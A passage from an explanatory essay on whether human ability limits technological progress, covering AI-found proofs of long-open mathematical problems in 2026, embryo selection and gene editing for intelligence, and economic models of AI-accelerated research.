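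None of this shows whether mathematicians were close to a limit. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and the solutions allow a more direct test. They might depend on ideas that people can't follow, on ideas people could have found but didn't look for, or on work people were about to finish anyway.

### A five-page counterexample

When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace because the rotation never moves anything out of it. An infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has infinitely many directions, but lengths and angles still make sense in it. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

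On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that the answer is no. An internal version of its model Claude had constructed an operator with no such subspace in a five-page proof, as Antipov reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean version of the proof, and it passed three independent proof checkers.

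Per Enflo and Charles Read had used the same general strategy decades earlier to construct operators without invariant subspaces in Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. But in 2023 Enflo, one of the people best placed to find a counterexample in a Hilbert space, posted a paper arguing that none exists.

Researchers could read and check the answer, so it wasn't too hard to understand, but it may have been very hard to find. Specialists had worked on the problem for decades without finding it. A short proof can be like a ten-character password, which is easy to type but almost impossible to guess. Similarly, Go professionals adopted better moves once programs had shown them.

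People may be especially likely to miss counterexamples to statements they believe. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, another mathematician had suggested the problem, and several independent mathematicians have since verified the result. Mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, which gave them a reason to look for a proof rather than a counterexample.

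### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the problem called 3-SAT, you have a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives positions for three of the switches, and at least one of the three has to be in its given position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. The best algorithms before 2026 avoided trying them all but still took about 1.3ⁿ steps for n switches, so ten more switches meant about 14 times as much work.

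In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm could avoid this exponential growth. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis became a standard assumption in computer science. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it with algorithms that take 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store such an input. The discovery changed what theorists believe but did not help anyone solve a real problem faster.

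Anthropic's model found the core algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* without human help, and the company published the paper with the label "Human understanding: some parts" (Anthropic, 2026). The paper cites 92 earlier works, so it is hardly independent of human mathematics. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the work of understanding and checking its proof, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo described the first version as completely unreadable, so the team wrote a clearer one before the release.

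Within days, researchers had posted simpler proofs, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that October. This suggests that readers struggled mainly with the writing rather than the idea, though the evidence would be stronger if we knew that the researchers had worked without AI. There was still more to explain, since in late October OpenAI's team planned to produce a fully readable proof, review it at an online meeting before the end of the year and meet in person in 2027.

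Researchers had been looking for faster ways to solve 3-SAT for decades, and Paturi had helped to invent one of the best. They hadn't found this algorithm because most of them believed the hypothesis, and because anyone who wanted a useful algorithm had no reason to explore methods that help only on impossibly large inputs. Of the big results of 2026, this one is probably the best example of something reachable that few people were looking for.

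### Navier–Stokes: following a human route

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The question can be asked with or without a smooth outside force pushing on the fluid.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the flow can blow up under a smooth force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI had told the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that it was about 100 pages long. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related problems for almost a year, with extensive help from AI models, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster thinks OpenAI chose the version with a force after hearing about their work. OpenAI denies having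 seen that work.

The approach came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Terence Tao (2026) explains, they start with a slow, large-scale flow and add a small, rapidly varying wave in one place. The large flow amplifies the wave exponentially but is barely affected by it until just before blowup, when the wave takes over and becomes the large flow for the next, smaller wave. By repeating this, they could make fluids blow up, but only with a force that was not perfectly smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster's September work did so with a smooth force for several equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

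On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again using AI heavily, released a proof of blowup with no outside force. This time they took another route that experts had expected to work. They used a computer to construct an approximate flow that keeps repeating its shape at smaller scales, then proved that a true solution lies close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that people could follow the general strategy, although the paper still needed a proper rewrite. A related proof for the Euler equations, written with Matei Coiculescu, was already readable.

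People were getting close to these results. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the problem had until recently been on track to become a success for mathematicians using AI as a tool, but that it was increasingly realistic that AI would produce most of a solution in a way that spoiled the problem as a source of further advances. In the week of the announcement, a separate group posted a promising candidate for blowup in the Euler equations. Tao (2026) called that work "relatively AI-light" because the group used language models mostly for secondary tasks such as searching the literature. The group found the candidate with a neural network trained on the equations, a kind of narrow software that a world without advanced AI could still have.

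Tao warned, however, that turning the candidate into a proof might still take enormous effort. People without advanced AI might have needed years or even decades more, but they already had a plausible plan, so it is hard to argue that the answer was beyond them.

OpenAI's proof also shows how hard it can be to tell whether people have understood something. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the proof's written argument doesn't correspond to its Lean version. A reader who mastered the written argument would therefore not have learned the one that the computer checked.

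### The Riemann hypothesis

A formula estimates how many prime numbers there are up to any number n. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of n. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000, well below a million, the square root of a trillion. Before 2026 nobody could prove that the error stays within this limit for every n.

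On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. The proof was Lean code with no written paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, pointed out that the code was probably longer than all the Lean that people had ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

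Computers checked the proof much faster than people could read it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these versions:

| Version | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 20 November | About 17 million lines |
| Unfinished guide for human readers | 22 November | 265 pages |
| Shortened Lean proof, readable edition | 25 November | 300,000 lines |
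| Shortened Lean proof, compact edition | 25 November | 76,000 lines |

Alpöge said that the written version ran to about 60,000 pages, after first claiming more than 250,000 as a joke, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The compact Lean edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so the original's length greatly exaggerates how much there is to understand. But Claude also helped to shorten it, and AI models helped Rubinstein write the guide, which still relies on thirteen unproved assumptions.

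The central idea comes from a human argument. In the 1940s André Weil proved an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler proof. Stepanov's argument uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated ones. If it has a tenfold zero at every solution of some equation, that equation can have at most ten solutions. To create the repeated zeros, Stepanov used a form of differentiation, the operation that gives the slope of a curve, but nobody knew a useful way to differentiate whole numbers.

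Claude solved this by imitating repeated zeros with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge singled out Claude's choice of length for the chain. The chain has √X links for primes up to X, so it would have a million links for primes up to a trillion.

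Alpöge had decided to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right place to try them. After that, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that AI could not have done it without months of guidance from such an expert. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that Alpöge could have done it without AI.

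This is the strongest case for a limit on human mathematics. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of two large areas of modern mathematics, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Each specialist knows only part of this mathematics, so a model that has learned all of it has an advantage that adding more specialists might not provide.

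But few people had been working on the Riemann hypothesis. In *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that nothing was happening on it and that he didn't expect anything to. Mathematicians avoided it because they had no promising ideas, so the difficulty partly explains the lack of effort. Still, a problem that almost nobody is working on is a poor measure of what thousands of people could do together.

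At least one person, Alessandro Masullo, had kept trying, working on a proof without AI for over a decade. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it. The draft may contain a usable idea, but it is not yet evidence that people were about to succeed.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves. Alpöge expects the argument to become far simpler. If people eventually understand the proof, the obstacle was finding it. A proof they still couldn't follow after decades of good explanations would be an example of one beyond human understanding.

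The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that this one does not. Such insight matters a lot for mathematics but less for technology, because people can use a theorem without understanding its proof, just as they can use a laptop without understanding its chip. They can even use a theorem before anyone has proved it, as number theorists did when they spent over a century working out the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis.

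### Which problems end up on the list

A list of old problems that AI solved leaves out the ones it tried and failed to solve, so it makes AI look stronger than it is. It also makes people look weaker, because it leaves out the many problems they had already solved. AI succeeded where people had failed on every item because only such problems could be on the list.

This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis than to the other problems. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named it in advance as the sign of a dangerously capable AI, rather than picking it afterwards because it had turned out to be easy for machines. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had also not expected a proof so soon. In July 2026 they predicted one in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they predicted 2035.

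Some of the problems that AI solved had only seemed open, because people had already solved them. Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). This supports the worry that as research becomes more specialised, the people who need a result won't find it, though ordinary search software could help.

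In other cases, people had been trying a harder approach. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture called VP≠VNP, which says that one basic formula for a table of numbers, the permanent, is much harder to compute than a very similar one, the determinant. One research programme had worked on the question for years using advanced geometry, which neither proof used. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that both proofs end with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book", though only after some highly nontrivial steps. People could probably have found such a proof, since two AI systems arrived at similar ones and the last step was familiar.

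OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October, may be a better candidate for an idea that people wouldn't have had. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to some problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, called the proof's central construction "some alien craziness". But according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz also suspected that a more natural proof exists. If so, people could have proved the theorem another way, and the strangeness of this proof is only weak evidence that they needed AI.

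### P versus NP

As of early December 2026, neither people nor AI had settled whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson put the chance that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it because of VP≠VNP. He thought a proof might come soon but would not guess when. Fortnow also believed that P and NP differ but saw no good approach to a proof, and he repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

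If Fortnow is right, P versus NP would be a poor example of a human ceiling, since machines would be stuck too. If AI settles it soon, nobody will know how long people would have taken, which is also the problem with the Riemann hypothesis. As a rough rule, a situation of unknown cause lasts about as long again as it already has. By that rule, people alone might have settled P versus NP, which dates from 1971, around 2080 and proved the Riemann hypothesis around 2190, so progress would have been very slow but would not have leveled off.

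A proof that P and NP differ would also show that some problems have no method of solution that stays fast as the problems get larger. This limit would not come from human brains, since it would apply equally to any ordinary computer, however capable the AI running on it.

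## Embryo selection and gene editing: raising human ability without AI

If human ability rose, any technological ceiling it sets would rise too. Evolution is far too slow to raise human ability within a few centuries, but parents can already choose among embryos by predicted intelligence, and biologists may one day edit embryos to increase it. Neither method needs advanced AI, so a world without it could still use both.

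### How a genetic score predicts IQ

Thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on intelligence. To find them, researchers compare the DNA and intelligence test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how strongly each variant is linked to the results. A laboratory can then take a few cells from an embryo, count its copies of each variant and add them up, giving more weight to variants with stronger links. Geneticists call the total a *polygenic score*.

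In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, so a couple can pick the one with the highest score. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, define the gain as the difference between the top-scoring embryo and the couple's average embryo. If r is the correlation between the score and IQ, the expected gain in IQ points is

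gain = i × 15r/√2

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population. Dividing by √2 accounts for scores varying less among siblings than among strangers. The factor i is how many standard deviations the best embryo typically is above the average, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

Suppose a score explains 14% of the variation in IQ. Then r is the square root of 0.14, or 0.37, and the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 4 points. With ten embryos, the expected gain is 1.54 × 4, or about 6 points. The same formula gives these gains for other scores:

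| Variation in IQ explained by the score | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 21% | 5.7 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos, and some of those won't lead to a birth. Each extra embryo also adds less than the one before. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain, and a genetic score that explained four times as much of the variation would have the same effect.

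### What people expected in 2014 and what companies sell now

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 11.5 points. They were in effect assuming a genetic score that explains half the variation in IQ. They still expected the effects over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. A later analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper bound for ten embryos at 9 points.

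The 2019 scores explained only about 5% of the variation. By 2026 the American company Herasight had a score that explained about 16% of the variation in a short reasoning test. The link was slightly weaker among siblings, but after correcting for the test's unreliability, it was equivalent to explaining about 21% of the variation in general ability. Selecting from ten embryos with that score would gain 7 or 8 points, about two-thirds of what Shulman and Bostrom projected. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel 2026) reports that Herasight claims gains of up to 9 points, which by the formula would take about 20 embryos. Outsiders can't fully check the score because the company keeps the details of how it is calculated secret.

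Nucleus Genomics, a competitor, projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If this is the difference between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo would be only about 7 points above the average. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including for IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

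### Scientific criticisms

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, argues that even the best possible score of this kind would explain only 14% of the variation among siblings' test results. That would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points, less than the 8 points by which a person's result typically changes on a retest a month later. Herasight's higher figure doesn't really contradict this, because its score explains about 13% among siblings without the correction for unreliable tests. The correction seems reasonable, since an embryo's genes affect its ability rather than its luck on one test, but the estimated gain depends heavily on it.

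A variant can also look useful when it isn't. Parents who carry it may provide better homes, in which case their children would do well even without inheriting it. Comparing siblings avoids most of this problem, but the results are sometimes strange. The Infinitesimal describes a study in which variants that seemed to raise IQ in children who inherited them tended to be linked to lower IQ in children when only the parents carried them, and nobody has a good explanation. Most of the data also come from people of European ancestry, so scores are less accurate for everyone else. Selecting for one trait may also change others that depend on the same genes.

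Predictions for individual children are very uncertain. If a genetic score explained 14% of the variation in IQ, a child's IQ would have a 95% chance of falling within about 27 points of the prediction, compared with 29 points for an embryo chosen at random. Karavani and colleagues studied large families with grown children and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. The European fertility society ESHRE calls such predictions highly unreliable.

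This uncertainty matters more to parents than to technological progress. If a million couples have children who gain 6 points on average, some of the children will be less able than predicted and others more, but the total effect on research will be about the same. Confounding and side effects are more serious, because they could reduce the average gain or harm many of the children in the same way.

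### Editing many genes at once

Selection can only use variants that the parents already carry, whereas editing could add others. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues calculated in *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) that editing ten variants could cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%. They did not model intelligence, and raising it would probably take many more edits. They note that each variant linked to a complex trait usually shifts it by less than 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. A gain of 15 points would therefore take at least 100 edits, even if every one worked.

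Nobody yet knows which edits to make. Association studies usually identify a stretch of DNA that is inherited as a block, and only some of the variants within it affect the trait. Editing the wrong one would be useless or even harmful. Scientists have engineered molecules that can make dozens of edits, but not the hundreds needed. Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years.

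Experiments on embryos are at a much earlier stage. Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University first tried CRISPR, which cuts both strands of DNA. The embryos lost large parts of chromosomes and sometimes whole ones, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). In 2026 Egli's team reported using base editing, which replaces single letters of DNA, to edit two sites without causing large deletions, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. But most of the embryos ended up with different genomes in different cells, and embryos stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein.

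Many countries ban pregnancies with edited embryos. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui spent three years in prison after announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018. The United States bars federal funding for most research that creates or destroys human embryos, although Egli's team found other funding. Embryo selection faces fewer legal obstacles in the United States, and several companies sell it. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), an opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, says that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening, even for disease, and that nobody should use it to select traits such as intelligence.

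### Schooling, IQ trends and brain implants

Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century without any genetic intervention, so 6 points from embryo selection would equal about 20 years of that rise. Better schooling, nutrition and health probably all contributed. Scores have since fallen in some countries. In Norway, the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found a decline among men born after about 1975. The decline also appeared between brothers, so it can't be due to some families having more children than others.

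The long rise in scores is a reason not to expect too much from a few extra points. Scores rose for most of the period in which American research productivity fell 41-fold. Either the higher scores reflected only a small improvement in research ability, or keeping growth steady became harder much faster than ability improved.

Each extra year of schooling also raises scores by roughly 1 to 5 points, but it delays the start of a career, as it did for American inventors.

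Brain–computer interfaces could also help people, by connecting their brains directly to machines. By 2023, implants let paralysed people produce 60 to 80 words a minute by trying to speak, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. This is a major benefit for people who can't talk, but it doesn't help anyone understand harder ideas. A faster connection to an ordinary computer might save researchers some time. A machine that could do their thinking for them would count as advanced AI, so it wouldn't be available in this scenario.

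### At least a generation before any effect

A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 would start research between about 2052 and 2057. If careers last 35 years, it would take about 17 more years for half of all researchers to come from selected embryos, even if every new researcher did. If editing many genes takes 30 years to develop, the first edited researchers would start work in the 2080s, around the time the UN expects the world's population to peak.

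*Iterated embryo selection* could produce larger gains without waiting for each generation to grow up. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn cells from them into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add up to 65 IQ points. But a genetic score based on living people may no longer predict ability for combinations of genes that nobody has ever had. Visscher and colleagues also warn that very large changes could leave an embryo unable to survive.

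Nobody can yet make human sperm and eggs in this way. According to the reference entry *iterated embryo selection*, the median forecaster on Metaculus expected the first birth from them by 2033. Without AI to help with the biology, it might take longer. The children would then need 25 to 30 years to grow up and train.

### Whether enough parents would use it

Most Americans accept embryo screening for health but not for intelligence. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* reports that nearly three-quarters of surveyed adults supported screening for the risk of certain conditions, while only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease. Opinion could change, as it did on IVF after the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978.

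People object to embryo screening partly because rich families would benefit first. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Fechtel worries that parents will feel pressure to screen so that their children can compete. Society would gain nothing if screening only improved a child's chance of getting into a good university. But everyone could benefit if these children grew up to do better research. That gives governments a reason to subsidise screening, and a subsidy might also reduce the inequality.

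Subsidies raise another objection, because a government that wanted more scientists would have a motive to pressure parents. In *A not so new eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that if parents ought to have the best children they can, the consequences look uncomfortably like those of the old eugenics. ASRM also worries about prejudice against disabled people and about parents who raise a child according to a score. These objections could keep use low for a long time, especially if stagnation seemed a distant problem.

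### Moving the ceiling or removing it

If every child came from the best of ten embryos chosen with the 14% score, the average IQ would rise by 6 points. The number of people above 145, now about one in 740, would roughly triple. If only 3% of children came from such embryos, which is close to the share of American babies born through IVF, the number above 145 would rise by about 6%.

Small average gains in ability can still matter when the problem is too few researchers. In a passage that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom argues that a drug that made 10 million scientists 1% better would be worth about 100,000 extra scientists. At a cognitive ceiling, the extra people at the top of the ability range would matter more than the average, because progress would require someone who could do what had been too hard for everyone before.

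Even embryo selection and gene editing might only raise the ceiling. Suppose it takes 30 years of study to master the smallest useful piece of a field. People who learned 10% faster would need about 27 years, leaving nearly three more for research. But if the amount to learn grew by 0.5% a year, training would take 30 years again after about two decades. To remove the ceiling, people would have to keep getting faster at learning for as long as the amount to learn kept growing.

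Genetic gains could build up over generations, unlike gains from schooling, because children inherit them and further selection or editing can add more. More capable researchers might also find better ways to select and edit. Each round would probably add less eventually, as useful variants ran out and brains reached limits on size and energy. And if McGinn is right that some problems need concepts no human mind can form, selecting among ordinary human embryos might never produce anyone who could solve them.

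That would still leave the ceiling well above the one today's minds impose. Anyone who expects technology to level off near the present human limit therefore has to argue that people will refuse to use these methods, that the methods won't work, or that progress will stop before the methods take effect. Widespread refusal is plausible. It is harder to argue that progress will stop first, because selection already works to some extent and American research shows no sign of nearing a cognitive ceiling.

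## How a human ceiling would change forecasts of AI-driven growth

AI's contribution to technology is the difference between how far technology would advance with AI and without it, so any forecast of that contribution depends on how far people would get alone.

The idea-production equation gives a rough estimate of the gap. As before, technology starts at a level of 1 and grows by 1% a year, β is 3 and λ is 1. Doubling technology means raising A^β from 1 to 8. Today's researchers raise it by 0.03 a year, so doubling takes about 233 years' worth of research at today's pace (7/0.03).

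A constant number of researchers would finish in 233 years. If their number fell by 1% a year, they would never finish, because they would do only 100 years' worth of research in the whole future. Now suppose AI makes total research effort grow by 25% a year. After t years, people and AI together have done

(e^(0.25t) − 1) / 0.25

years' worth of research, which passes 233 after about 16 years. Here is how many years each path takes to reach several levels of technology:

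| Level of technology | Constant researchers | Researchers fall by 1% a year | AI makes effort grow by 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 24 | 28 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 79 | 157 | 12 |
| 2 | 233 | Never | 16 |
| 4 | 2,100 | Never | 25 |

Forecasts for the next decade or two don't depend much on whether people would have reached a ceiling without AI, but forecasts for later centuries do. AI reaches a level of 1.2 about 16 years before a constant workforce would and 20 years before a shrinking one. At a level of 2, AI is 217 years ahead of a constant workforce, and a shrinking one would never reach that level.

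The 25% figure is an assumption. If 1% more effort produced 0.5% more output (λ = 0.5), doubling would take about 27 years. If effort stopped growing after ten years and stayed at 12 times today's level, doubling would take about 25 years.

Research effort could also grow much faster. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) estimates that if software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. The estimate relies on a rough figure for how much computing a brain does, and most chips have other uses.

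### AI researchers that still need human workers

Automated researchers run on hardware that people still have to build. Trammell and Korinek therefore assume that the hardware available for research grows with the economy, whose output depends on technology (A) and the number of workers (W). With A × W in place of the number of researchers, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = a × (A × W)^λ × A^(−β) = a × W^λ × A^(λ−β)

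Better technology now helps to increase the supply of researchers, which partly offsets ideas getting harder to find. With β at 3 and λ at 1, the exponent on A goes from −3 to −2. If the population grows by 1% a year, long-run technological growth rises from a third of a percent to half a percent a year.

If the population falls by 1% a year, this version of the equation still produces a plateau, at 1.73 times today's level instead of 1.59. A one-off tenfold jump in research effort would raise the plateau to about 4.6 times today's level. The plateau would disappear only if machines also built the chips and power stations, so that output no longer depended on the number of human workers. Trammell and Korinek suggest that a burst of automated research could bring such machines sooner, which might make a temporary acceleration permanent.

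### What kind of AI each ceiling calls for

If technology slows because researchers are scarce, AI systems no better than ordinary scientists would be enough to speed it up again, provided they are cheap and numerous. Adding one would not take the 25 years needed to raise and train a scientist, because a copy would start with everything the original had learned.

Running more copies of an AI may not help if the limit is understanding. If an advance depends on an idea that no human can grasp, a million AI systems with the same limitation would fail, just as a million people would. But a cognitive ceiling need not be that absolute. People might run out of time to learn a field, or nobody might know both of the specialities that need connecting. An AI that reasoned no better than a good mathematician but had read all of mathematics could get past those obstacles. Only problems like those McGinn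 describes would require a different kind of mind.

If physics set the limit, AI would reach much the same limit sooner. The need for experiments is a softer constraint. Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and six to test. An AI that designed drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to six, and a more intelligent AI would still have to wait six years for the tests. But it might choose better drugs to test. If nine candidates in ten now fail, perfect choices would yield ten times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials.

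Markets could also waste the extra ideas. Goldschlag and Ozimek, economists at the Economic Innovation Group, point out that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth stayed weak. They rely on the finding by Fort and colleagues that companies still get plenty of patents from their research. If so, they argue, millions of AI geniuses might not automatically cause a boom, because ideas would still spread too slowly from leading companies to the rest. They accept that AI could raise growth in other ways, such as by making some goods and services cheaper to provide. AI might also help lagging companies copy the leaders, which would ease the problem Goldschlag and Ozimek describe.

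### How much of the bottleneck is human thinking

Magnus Vinding, who writes about ethics and the long-term future, describes two opposing models of progress. In one, individual human thinking is by far the main bottleneck, so the economy would start doubling within months or weeks once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks. In the other, thinking is one bottleneck among many, along with factories, instruments, energy and materials, so growth would stay roughly on its old trend even if machines outdid people at almost everything.

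Vinding favours the model with many bottlenecks. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet the world economy's growth slowed from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, partly because population growth slowed. Many machines also have little room left to improve. Electric motors, for example, already turn about 90% of the energy they use into motion.

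However, we would also expect slow growth so far if human thinking were the main bottleneck. If people do all ten equally long steps of a project and computers then make nine of them instant, the project goes ten times faster. Better computers can't speed up those nine steps any further, but making the tenth instant too would remove all the remaining time. Ordinary software still leaves people to decide what to try next and what the results mean, so its modest effect on growth is weak evidence of what a machine that could also do that would achieve.

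Vinding can reply that factories or experiments would then become the slowest step. They surely would at some point, but by then progress might be many times faster than it is today.

The choice of model affects forecasts both with and without advanced AI. If human thinking is the main bottleneck, AI will make a huge difference, and a world without it is in danger of stagnating. If there are many bottlenecks, AI will help less, and a cognitive ceiling is less likely to be what stops progress. So people who expect explosive growth because AI would remove the limits of human thought have reason to take a human ceiling seriously, while people who doubt the explosion because of other bottlenecks have reason to doubt the ceiling too.

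### Whether AI would run out of easy discoveries too

Some forecasters expect AI systems to improve themselves faster and faster. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad argues that such claims need far better evidence than anyone has given. Thorstad expects AI to hit bottlenecks and physical limits, and observes that exponential increases in computing power have tended to bring only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

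Thorstad also argues that AI can't escape fishing out, the tendency for easy discoveries to come first. AI may cope better than people with the burden of knowledge, but fishing out is "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI would still face harder problems once the easy ones were solved.

This is a good reason to expect each advance to get harder, but it doesn't settle whether growth slows down. Trammell and Korinek show that what matters is whether better technology adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles whenever technology doubles, and λ is 1:

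| Field | β | Effort needed for the next doubling | AI researchers available | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | Twice as many | 0.57 times as long |
| Whole economy | 3 | 8 times as much | Twice as many | 4 times as long |

Progress speeds up with the β for chips, even though ideas keep getting harder to find, but slows down with the β for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that progress in AI software would also speed up. Computing could therefore advance explosively while the rest of the economy progressed much more slowly, at least until chips reached their physical limits.

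Part of the apparent fishing out of ideas may also depend on who does the research. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which new ideas are combinations of old ones, and people find them harder to make partly because the brain can't consider many ideas at once. A larger AI model might handle bigger combinations, which would lower β. If that is right, some of the past fall in research productivity reflects a human cognitive limit, though no one has measured how much.

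Thorstad also argues only against machine intelligence rising by orders of magnitude through self-improvement, not against AI-driven growth in general. The opening example involves no such intelligence explosion. In it, AI doubles technology in 16 years with a β of 3, which already allows for ideas becoming much harder to find.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that extra intelligence eventually stops helping because production also needs physical things. A better recipe can improve a meal, but somebody still has to cook it. Their equation for total output Y is

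Y = [τPᵖ + (1 − τ)Iᵖ]^(1/p)

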